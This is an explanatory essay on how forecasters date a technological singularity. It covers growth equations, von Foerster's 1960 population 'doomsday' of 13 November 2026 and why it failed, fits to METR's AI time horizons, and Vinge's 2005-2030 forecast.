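# Dating the technological singularity: what "singularity", "knee" and "takeoff" mean on a growth curve

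## Growth curves and the words for their turning points

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition to technological change so fast or alien that human affairs could not continue in their present form. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote of such a singularity in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann. Since 1960, many people have tried to predict when it will happen.

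Published estimates of the turning point lie decades apart. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues gave the date as 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used data on population, economic output and share prices to estimate 2052, give or take ten years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists a formula for major shifts in human thought that converges on 2053, an analysis of economic crises that gives about 2080, and a study of progress in physics that puts the midpoint in 1925.

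Part of this spread comes from different data, and much of the rest comes from different meanings of "singularity". Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including the moment when growth starts to slow down and the point at which progress becomes infinitely fast. The 1925 date marks a slowdown and the 2052 date marks the point where an equation goes to infinity, so the two do not contradict each other. Readers need to know which kind of curve a forecaster used to tell what a date marks.

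### Four growth equations

Each curve follows from a rule that relates how fast a quantity grows to its current size. In these rules, x is the quantity, t is time and dx/dt is the amount x gains per unit of time.

In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, so dx/dt = kx for some positive constant k. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value, and x doubles every 0.69/k units of time. It eventually passes any given level but is finite at every date.

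In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve their successors, works through one equation of this type, dx/dt = kx ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a starting value x₀ above 1, the solution is x = x₀^(e^(kt)), which is finite at every time t. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares every ten years reaches 4 after ten years, 16 after twenty, 256 after thirty and 65,536 after forty.

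The simplest form of hyperbolic growth obeys dx/dt = kx². Sandberg gives Michael Kremer's 1993 population model as an example. In it, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the yearly increase rises with the square of the population. The solution is x = 1/(k(t* − t)), where t* = 1/(kx₀) and x₀ is the value of x at t = 0. As t approaches t*, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the calendar date on which it falls is the blow-up date. Any exponent above 1 also produces a finite-time singularity, but the exponent changes how fast x grows as the date approaches.

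Logistic growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest in absolute terms at the inflection point, where x reaches half of K and the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) switches from positive to negative. After that, the curve levels off towards the ceiling.

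| Growth | Equation | Behaviour at late times | Finite-time singularity? | Inflection point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | Doubles at a constant pace | No | No |
| Double exponential | dx/dt = kx ln x | Doubles ever faster, finite on every date | No | No |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | Reaches infinity at t* | Yes | No |
| Logistic | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K) | Levels off at K | No | Yes, at K/2 |

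Growth can be superexponential, meaning faster than exponential, without reaching infinity at a finite date. Economists often miss this because their usual equation, dx/dt = kx^r, produces exponential growth at r = 1 and blows up at any larger r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern held, the measure would accelerate forever but never reach infinity. Curves other than the hyperbola can also blow up, such as the solution to dx/dt = x(ln x)².

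Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. When Johansen and Sornette fitted a curve from the hyperbolic family to world population, it implied an infinite number of people in 2078, which they called "clearly impossible on a finite Earth". They read such a date as a sign of a coming change of regime. Sandberg similarly argues that the theory of gravity also contains mathematical singularities, which physicists treat as marking the theory's limits rather than as a reason to discard it. This defence seems fair, but if some unmodelled force must take over before t*, the equation can't be used to predict when that will happen or what comes next.

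### Fixed and shrinking doubling times

Two quantities can both start at 1 and double in the first ten years, then grow differently. One might keep doubling every ten years, while each doubling of the other takes half as long as the one before, following x = 20/(20 − t), with t in years.

| Year | Fixed doubling time | Doubling time that halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
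| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite |

If a quantity takes 10 years to double, then 5 years to double again, then 2.5, and so on, the intervals add up to 20 years, so it doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. Ray Solomonoff used the same kind of sum in a 1985 model of machine intelligence. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and AI systems running on those computers do the research, each doubling halves the wait for the next. The singularity then arrives after 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years.

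Shrinking doubling times lead to a blow-up date only if they shrink fast enough. If successive doublings took 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the first ten would take about 29 years and the first hundred about 52. The total time would grow past any limit, so the quantity would have no blow-up date even though each doubling was quicker than the one before.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip around a feedback loop takes, such as the time an AI system needs to design and train its successor. If generation time has any floor above zero, only finitely many improvements can happen before a given date, so no singularity occurs, however large each improvement is. A floor looks likely because chips take time to make and models take time to train. On this argument, real feedback loops should normally produce superexponential growth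 without a singularity.

### Telling the curves apart

On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, exponential growth is a straight line. A double exponential and a hyperbola bend upwards, and a logistic curve bends downwards. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population since the year 0 this way and found a strong upward bend, which rules out a constant doubling time for the whole period.

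Plotting 1/x against time tests for a simple hyperbola, which appears as a straight line. In the worked example, 1/x = 1 − t/20, so the line falls from 1 to 0.5 at year 10, 0.25 at year 15 and zero at year 20. Extending the line to the time axis gives the blow-up date.

Small measurement errors can shift the extrapolated blow-up date by years. Suppose the starting value is known exactly and x is measured at year 5, when its true value is 1.33. A measurement 5 percent too high puts the blow-up at year 17.5, and one 5 percent too low puts it at year 23.75. The same errors at year 10 give years 19.1 and 21.1. The date is even less certain if the family of curve is also in doubt. During the first ten years, the two quantities in the table are never more than about 6 percent apart, with the exponential slightly ahead. Noisy data from that decade could therefore fit either curve, and so support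 either a blow-up in year 20 or none at all.

Johansen and Sornette found direct fits to their series "highly degenerate", meaning many different solutions matched the data almost equally well. So they fixed the blow-up date in advance and checked how straight the plot was. For population they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three captured the acceleration. A later date matched recent centuries better and early ones worse. When they let the date vary freely in a simple fit, they got 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American share indices, all at least 15 years after their headline date of 2052.

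Measurements of AI cover years, while those series cover centuries, and they leave the shape of the curve at least as uncertain. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that a system completes half the time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, fitted four curves to these results: an exponential, an accelerating curve, one that could grow faster or slower than exponentially, and one that levelled off. They matched the past about equally well. But the exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average and the accelerating curve in December 2029, while the one that levelled off almost never reached it. The reanalysis also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the data barely shifted the estimated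 date from the range its author had assumed beforehand. METR (2026) also acknowledges that it has little data on how superexponential future growth in the horizon will be.

The early part of a logistic curve is the hardest case because it barely differs from an exponential. A quantity that starts at 1, initially doubles every ten years and has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 after 50 years, compared with 32 under exponential growth. With a ceiling of a million, the difference at year 50 is less than a hundredth of a percent. The inflection point comes near year 100 with the lower ceiling and near year 200 with the higher one, but 50 years of data with errors of a few percent would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

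### Inflection points and turning points

In everyday speech, a turning point is any moment of decisive change. Business and technology writers often use "inflection point" to mean the moment when growth takes off. On a logistic curve, however, the inflection point is where growth is fastest, and after it growth only slows. The quantity is then at half its maximum height and continues to rise.

Writers on epidemics also use these terms inconsistently. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* uses "turning point" for 13 April and "inflection point" only for a change in the sign of the second derivative. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, on the 2003 SARS epidemic in Toronto, uses "turning point" both for the levelling-off of a wave and for the moment when the disease began to spread faster again.

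The Toronto study's method could detect three such points only ten, five and seven days after they had happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Advance predictions do sometimes succeed. The Shanghai forecasters finished their work on 10 April, three days before the turning point they had predicted. They had the advantage of knowing that local epidemics end, whereas nobody knows the ceiling on AI capability, or whether a useful one exists.

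In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading AI systems and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had fitted an exponential to the same measure. The disagreement comes partly from the method. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the few longest and latest horizons the most influence, while METR used logarithms, which give each doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either view.

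Later results count against the simple version of Ge and colleagues' curve. A logistic curve less than doubles after its inflection. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reproduced METR's plot from its public data and described an exponential increase up to the last point, Claude Mythos in May 2026. At the forum reanalysis's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, time horizons would rise about sixfold in the eleven months from June 2025. Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve that treats reasoning ability separately and has its inflection on 6 June 2026. That curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so data up to May barely test it.

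### What a date can mark

Forecasts of the singularity use five kinds of date. One is the blow-up date, when a curve fitted to past growth reaches infinity. The best known is von Foerster's, 13 November 2026.

A threshold date, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2045, is the date at which a curve crosses a level the forecaster has chosen. An exponential curve has no special point (where the "knee" appears depends on how someone draws the graph), so the date depends on the choice of level. In the worked example, the quantity that grows at a steady rate passes 1,000 around year 100 and a million around year 200. The hyperbola passes the same two levels about a week apart, just before year 20. The forum reanalysis took its 125-year horizon from one forecasting group's milestone for automated coding, so its dates are good only if that horizon does correspond to automated coding.

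A trend break is a date when the slope of a fitted trend changes, for instance when the doubling time falls from seven months to four. Growth can be exponential both before and after the break, and a break by itself doesn't imply that growth will become infinite or reach a ceiling. An inflection point, as on the logistic curve, marks when growth starts to slow. The remaining kind of date is that of a named event, such as the first machine with greater than human intelligence, which the writer Vernor Vinge expected between 2005 and 2030. An event date doesn't need a curve, but it needs a definition that observers could agree had been met.

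Some of these dates also depend on the unit of measurement. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which therefore grows exponentially. The logarithm of a logistic curve has no inflection point, because the curve's proportional growth rate falls from the start. Nguyen and Fithian found a related unevenness in METR's scale, where going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

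A blow-up date is more robust, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity on the same date as the quantity itself. But the infinity may come only from the choice of measure. For example, the average time a machine runs between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent, and there is nothing paradoxical about a perfectly reliable machine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would likewise mean perfect reliability at the sort of task in the test, and that the system might still lack abilities that people have.

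A single growth curve could have several of these dates. The same study describes a path on which AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI systems take over the work, holds steady at a higher level once generation times can shrink no further, and finally falls as capability nears a ceiling. An observer could date a trend break near the start of the rise, any number of thresholds along the way and, much later, an inflection point. A hyperbola fitted during the rise would also give a blow-up date, though capability would still be finite on that date.

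## Von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of human population estimates and found that it went to infinity late in 2026. They called this blow-up date "doomsday". *Doomsday* appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They wrote nothing about intelligent machines, but the feedback they described, in which more people make it possible to support still more people, resembles the one in many later arguments about runaway technology.

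### The coalition assumption

Population models usually start from dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. The authors called a the "productivity" of the population. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. The simplest such rule, a = a₀ − a₁N, gives the logistic curve, and the authors accepted that it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

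They doubted that it fits people. Animals that communicate poorly have to compete, each against all the others. People can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts as one player in a two-player game against nature. A bigger coalition might handle hazards better and raise living standards, in which case a would rise with N. The support they offered for this was thin, little more than a sentence on the growth of societies, cities and mass communication. They then wrote the idea as

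a = a₀N^(1/k)

and left the constants a₀ and k for the data to settle. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k). Dividing both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrating gives N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t), which rearranges to

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

Here t₀ is the blow-up date. The growth rate at time t is k/(t₀ − t), so if k is close to 1, the rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left. With 67 years left, it is about 1.5 percent a year, and with ten years left, it is about 10 percent.

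### Fitting 24 estimates

The authors searched the literature for estimates of world population and kept 24 of them, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Their references include encyclopedias, almanacs, a League of Nations yearbook and a United Nations bulletin. They dropped figures that they suspected of merely repeating other figures, and they left 1958 out of the calculation itself. The method of least squares, which finds the curve with the smallest total squared error, gave three values:

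- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root-mean-square deviation of the data from the curve was about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his co-authors had introduced a as a "weak function" of N, but a k this close to 1 makes the dependence strong. Doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate, which is nearly the simple hyperbolic rule dx/dt = kx².

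Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1 or the year 1000, so the early figures behind the 7 percent error over two millennia are scholars' reconstructions, and some of their smoothness may come from how the scholars filled the gaps. The margin of 5.5 years assumes that the curve has the right shape and that k is close to 0.99. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, points out that a blow-up in 2100 with k = 1.17 also looks like a decent fit by eye.

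Two of the paper's secondary numbers don't follow from its formulas. The time the population needs to grow by a factor p is (1 − p^(−1/k))(t₀ − t). For a doubling, with k = 0.990, the coefficient is 1 − 2^(−1.0101), or 0.503, so the population should double in about half the time left. The printed coefficient is 0.445, which would be right only if k were about 1.18. With k = 0.990, the population grows by only 79 percent in 44.5 percent of the remaining time. The printed a₀ is 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but the paper's K and k imply about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Rounding the exponent to 1 gives the printed value. Neither error changes the date, because t₀ came directly from the fit.

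### Friday the thirteenth

A fraction of 0.87 of a year is 317.6 days, which gives a date around midday on 14 November. Since the authors rounded t₀ to a hundredth of a year, or 3.7 days, it could fall anywhere from 12 to 16 November. That range includes Friday the thirteenth, which was also von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) noted.

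The choice of day was a joke. The paper gives an error range of May 2021 to May 2032, about 4,000 days, without stating a confidence level. Its estimate amounts to the 2020s or a little later.

There are other signs that they were enjoying themselves. They ran the curve backwards and got 200,000 people a million years ago and a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time put the age of the universe at 24 billion years at most. Their most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". Historian Alan MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers an earlier draft in which humanity would "choke". In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted how much of the paper was a performance.

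According to the formula, the squeezing would have come very late. It gives a population of 62 trillion one day before doomsday. On the paper's figure of 52.7 million square miles of land, each person would still have had about 2.2 square metres. An hour before doomsday, each would have had less than a tenth of a square metre.

Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that Charlemagne, given the equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. They showed no working for this. The errors are about a quarter of the time then remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and for the 1960 paper, so most of the improvement comes from being closer to the date.

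They also argued that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last data point. That is true of time, but over the same interval the projected population rises from under three billion to infinity.

An earlier observer could have found a different date. According to Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall wrote in an October 2026 essay in *Science* that someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

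### A curve that was too low

The press enjoyed the paper, but some specialists attacked it. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest man to "cry extinction of the human race", this time using equations, and Walt Kelly worked the paper into his comic strip *Pogo*. *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, according to a bibliography by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby (in *Papers on World Population*). Some of the mathematicians and demographers who wrote in called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

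All three authors signed the published replies, but von Foerster wrote them alone, defending the mathematics in a serious tone. MacEachern found that he took one spoof letter seriously and wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned just before publication that the letter was a spoof.

In April 1962 the three authors published another article in *Science*, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In demography, a projection works out what would happen if certain assumptions held, while a forecast states what will happen. The 1960 paper contains both. Its subtitle gives a projection, that the number of people heads to infinity on the given date if the growth of the past two thousand years continues. The text also makes a forecast, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". The projection is hard to fault, but it leaves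 open whether that growth will continue.

Many readers took the forecast seriously. SciTechDaily reports that textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography included the equation up to the 1980s. A chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason the world needed pesticides. It also appeared in a 1971 abortion case before the United States Supreme Court, as evidence that the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

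The prediction lasted partly because population figures kept seeming to support it. The mathematician James Serrin returned to the question in *Science* in 1975 with *Is Doomsday on Target?*, and Umpleby followed in 1987 with *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The table compares the formula, evaluated at the start of each year, with recorded population. The recorded figures are rounded United Nations estimates, except those for 1927 and 2026, which come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

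| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth rate in the formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite |

For more than thirty years the formula underestimated world population, by 12 percent in 1975 and 6 percent in 1990. Demographers' projections in the 1960s and 1970s were lower still, so the hyperbola was more accurate than they were, as Birchenall points out. The predicted and actual populations cross around 1993, the year SciTechDaily gives for the formula's failure. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has population ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Because the two lines cross at about that time, a small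 difference in the data is enough to explain the disagreement.

The hyperbola's distinctive prediction is that the growth rate keeps rising, but it had stopped rising decades before 1993. According to Popular Science, the world reached two billion people in 1927, four billion in 1974, five billion in 1987 and eight billion in 2022. Those milestones imply average growth of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.3 percent a year over the three intervals, while the formula gives 1.3, 2.2 and 5.9 percent. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," and that growth had peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out.

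At the start of the 1960s, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted, so when it grew more slowly than predicted, the two figures at first moved closer together. Judged by population alone, the formula became more accurate between 1975 and 1990, even though the growth rate it predicted was already too high. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the error much sooner.

### The day itself

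About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), a Polish report published that day, compared the doomsday date with the latest United Nations projection, in which the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declines.

UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) wrongly described the model as exponential and said that population had failed to keep growing exponentially. The forecast went wrong because it assumed an ever-rising growth rate. Exponential growth from the formula's own 1960 values, a population of 2.8 billion growing at 1.5 percent a year, would have reached about 7.5 billion by 13 November 2026, not far below the true figure.

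Historians and demographers disagreed about how much credit the paper deserves. Von Foerster and his coauthors had recommended a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. MacEachern observes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, and concludes that the world did roughly what von Foerster recommended. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer. By von Foerster's reasoning, a constant population needs a birth rate equal to one divided by the average life span, so the birth rate needed to hold population steady has fallen as lives have lengthened.

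Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, was harsher, telling Popular Science that there was never any reason to expect growth to keep accelerating and that specialists knew this in 1960. In his view, birth rates would have fallen even without coercive programmes such as China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilizations. That weakens the idea that growth slowed through a deliberate correction like the peoplo-stat. MacEachern's archive also supports this view. He describes von Foerster's sympathetic answer to a Nova Scotia woman who wrote in 1960 asking for the right to limit her own family, and suggests that von Foerster may have trusted women's free choices to solve the problem.

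Birchenall ended his essay with a mock doomsday prediction that if the whole world lost population at Japan's rate of 0.77 percent a year, the last person would be gone by 5 May 3108. At that constant rate, nearly two million people would remain on that date, so the joke must rest on some further assumption.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The simplest explanation is that the growth came from falling death rates, which can fall only so far. Better food, sanitation and medicine meant that more children survived, as Spears explains, though people were not having many more children than before. Once most children live, parents tend to have fewer. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual causes of the fall in births: family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities and lower child mortality.

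Biology would in any case have kept population from following the hyperbola to the end. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so if every one of them had a child every year and nobody died, population would grow by about 25 percent a year. The formula's growth rate passes that limit about four years before doomsday.

That explains why the curve had to fail, but not why it fitted in the first place. Michael Kremer's 1993 model offers a mechanism, and in its simplest form it takes a few lines. Let output be AN^α, where A is the level of technology and α is a number below 1. Because land is fixed, each extra person adds less than the last. Suppose that population rises until income per person falls to subsistence level, y*. Then AN^(α−1) = y*, so N = (A/y*)^(1/(1−α)), and better technology shows up as more people rather than richer people. Now suppose that each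 person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so that A grows at the rate gN. Population then grows at the rate gN/(1 − α), and

dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α),

which is a hyperbola with k = 1. Von Foerster's coalitions have become a loop between technology and food.

The loop works only if people produce technology and technology in turn increases the population. The fall in fertility broke the second link. In rich countries, extra output now raises incomes, and families with higher incomes have not had more children.

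The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this broken link also ended hyperbolic growth in the economy. In his account, the doubling time of world output shrank for millennia until around 1960, when population also left its hyperbolic path. Societies kept investing, but in machines. A tractor raises the harvest but doesn't invent anything, so higher output no longer led to more inventors.

Fewer births in the 1960s can't explain a slowdown in invention during the same decade, because a child born in 1965 was unlikely to invent anything before the late 1980s. Alexander notes other complications, including that a growing share of people became researchers while the easy discoveries ran out. His account better explains why acceleration did not resume than why it stopped when it did.

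Alexander argues that AI could restore the missing half of the loop. If money can buy computing power, and AI systems running on it can do research, then output again produces researchers. These systems wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people, as long as more money could buy more of them, and they wouldn't take twenty years to mature. Alexander expects some other bottleneck to appear eventually. Still, the failure of the 1960 forecast is weaker evidence against an AI-driven acceleration than it first appears, because such an acceleration would not depend on the link that failed.

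Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, keeps the hyperbola in a different way. He suggests that growth has moved from population to human development, with societies using their gains to improve people's lives instead of adding more people. He also extrapolates a hyperbolic model of innovation to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the emergence of a "global brain" of people and computers linked by the web. The proposed shift to human development fits the fall in fertility, but it makes the claim of hyperbolic growth harder to test. A forecaster who changes the quantity after the old one leaves the curve needs new data and a new fit, and cannot rely on the old quantity's two-thousand-year record.

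### Refitting the population curve

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeated the original exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that a single hyperbola does not fit the whole record. Population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, then gradually faster. It followed a simple hyperbola only from around 1700, with a blow-up in 2030. This date is well within von Foerster's margin of error, but the new curve covers only about three centuries of data, while von Foerster's covered two millennia.

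In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he cites a linear relation between population and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two quantities that accelerate together will correlate whether or not one causes the other. His explanation also conflicts with Alexander's reading of history, in which the Industrial Revolution leaves no visible break in the growth of total output, although the two men study different quantities.

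In the twenty-first century the plot of 1/N, which is a straight line for a hyperbola, bends away before it reaches zero. Yakovenko describes the bend by replacing the hyperbola with

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²),

where C is a constant, t₀ is still 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 the extra term hardly matters and the curve looks hyperbolic. Near 2030 it takes over, and the infinity becomes a peak. He fits the rise in carbon dioxide with a related curve, which puts the peak in annual emissions in 2030 as well.

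Yakovenko's formula has the population peaking in 2030 at roughly 8.3 billion, only about 2 percent above its 2023 level. The world had already reached that number by November 2026. Because the curve is symmetrical, the population would fall back to its 2000 level, about six billion, by 2060. The United Nations expects growth to continue for more than half a century after Yakovenko's peak, so a few more years of population data should be enough to tell which forecast is wrong.

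## Vinge's 2005 to 2030 and the meanings of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, helped popularise the term "technological singularity" with a 1993 essay. The word "singularity" was already in use, but Vinge changed its meaning by applying it to the creation of minds more intelligent than humans. Unlike von Foerster, he did not fit an equation. He wrote that he would be surprised if this event came before 2005 or after 2030.

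### From von Neumann to Good

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam was paraphrasing and didn't make clear which of them chose the word. He gave no date and didn't mention intelligent machines. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he wrote the first draft of the obituary in haste, so the exact wording may not mean much.

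If the phrase "essential singularity" was deliberate, it means something wilder than a pole, the kind of point where a hyperbola goes to infinity. Within any distance of an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam compared von Neumann's way of forecasting history to "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. The method cannot pass through a singular point. Together the two remarks suggest that prediction breaks down, though that is a lot to read into an anecdote.

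In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes a note in which he says he finished the first draft in April 1963, so he was allowing about 37 years.

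Good's argument doesn't establish how fast or how far the explosion would go. Suppose the first machine-designed machine is 10 percent better than its designer, the next is 5 percent better than that, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21 percent.

### What Vinge dated

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied Ulam's word to the arrival of Good's machine. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal technological progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He allowed four routes to it:

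- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge wrote that he based his forecast largely on that trend. But he didn't state how much computing power a superhuman mind would need, so his forecast doesn't identify a year when the hardware trend reaches a required level. He first wrote that the event would happen within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he added calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

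Vinge comes closest to a calculation in the essay when he describes a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside that range, though he didn't say he took it from there.

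Others at the workshop disagreed with Moravec. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap closes by 2007 and the larger one in 2042, so uncertainty about neurons alone could move the date by 35 years.

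Software adds more uncertainty. Vinge expected many false starts, so the first self-aware machines would need hardware much more powerful than the brain. He also warned that if people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge (2005) told a conference that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though he still considered it the most likely future barring a catastrophe.

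By late 2026, nearly 22 of the window's 26 years had passed. Vinge was right that nobody would create a superhuman mind before 2005, and he could still be right about 2030. Some heads of AI companies say the explosion has already begun. Vinge's looser wording, "within thirty years", has done worse, because that period ended in March 2023.

Deciding whether the event has happened is harder. Vinge wrote in 1993 that chess programs could already beat almost all humans, but he clearly didn't count this as the event. He also thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a generous reading of his third route, that pair was already superhuman. In 2005 he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", which makes the second route just as hard to judge.

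Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight. A weakly superhuman machine might come years before a strongly superhuman one, and Vinge doesn't specify in his forecast which he meant.

A slow transition would also be harder to date than a fast one. In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a "hard takeoff" that might last less than 100 hours and a "soft takeoff" that would last years and whose beginning and end would be open to debate. Historians could date a hard takeoff to within a week, but if a soft takeoff started in 2029, people could still disagree about whether his prediction of 2005 to 2030 was right.

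### Three schools and nine meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that people were mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He described a modest and a strong version of each idea.

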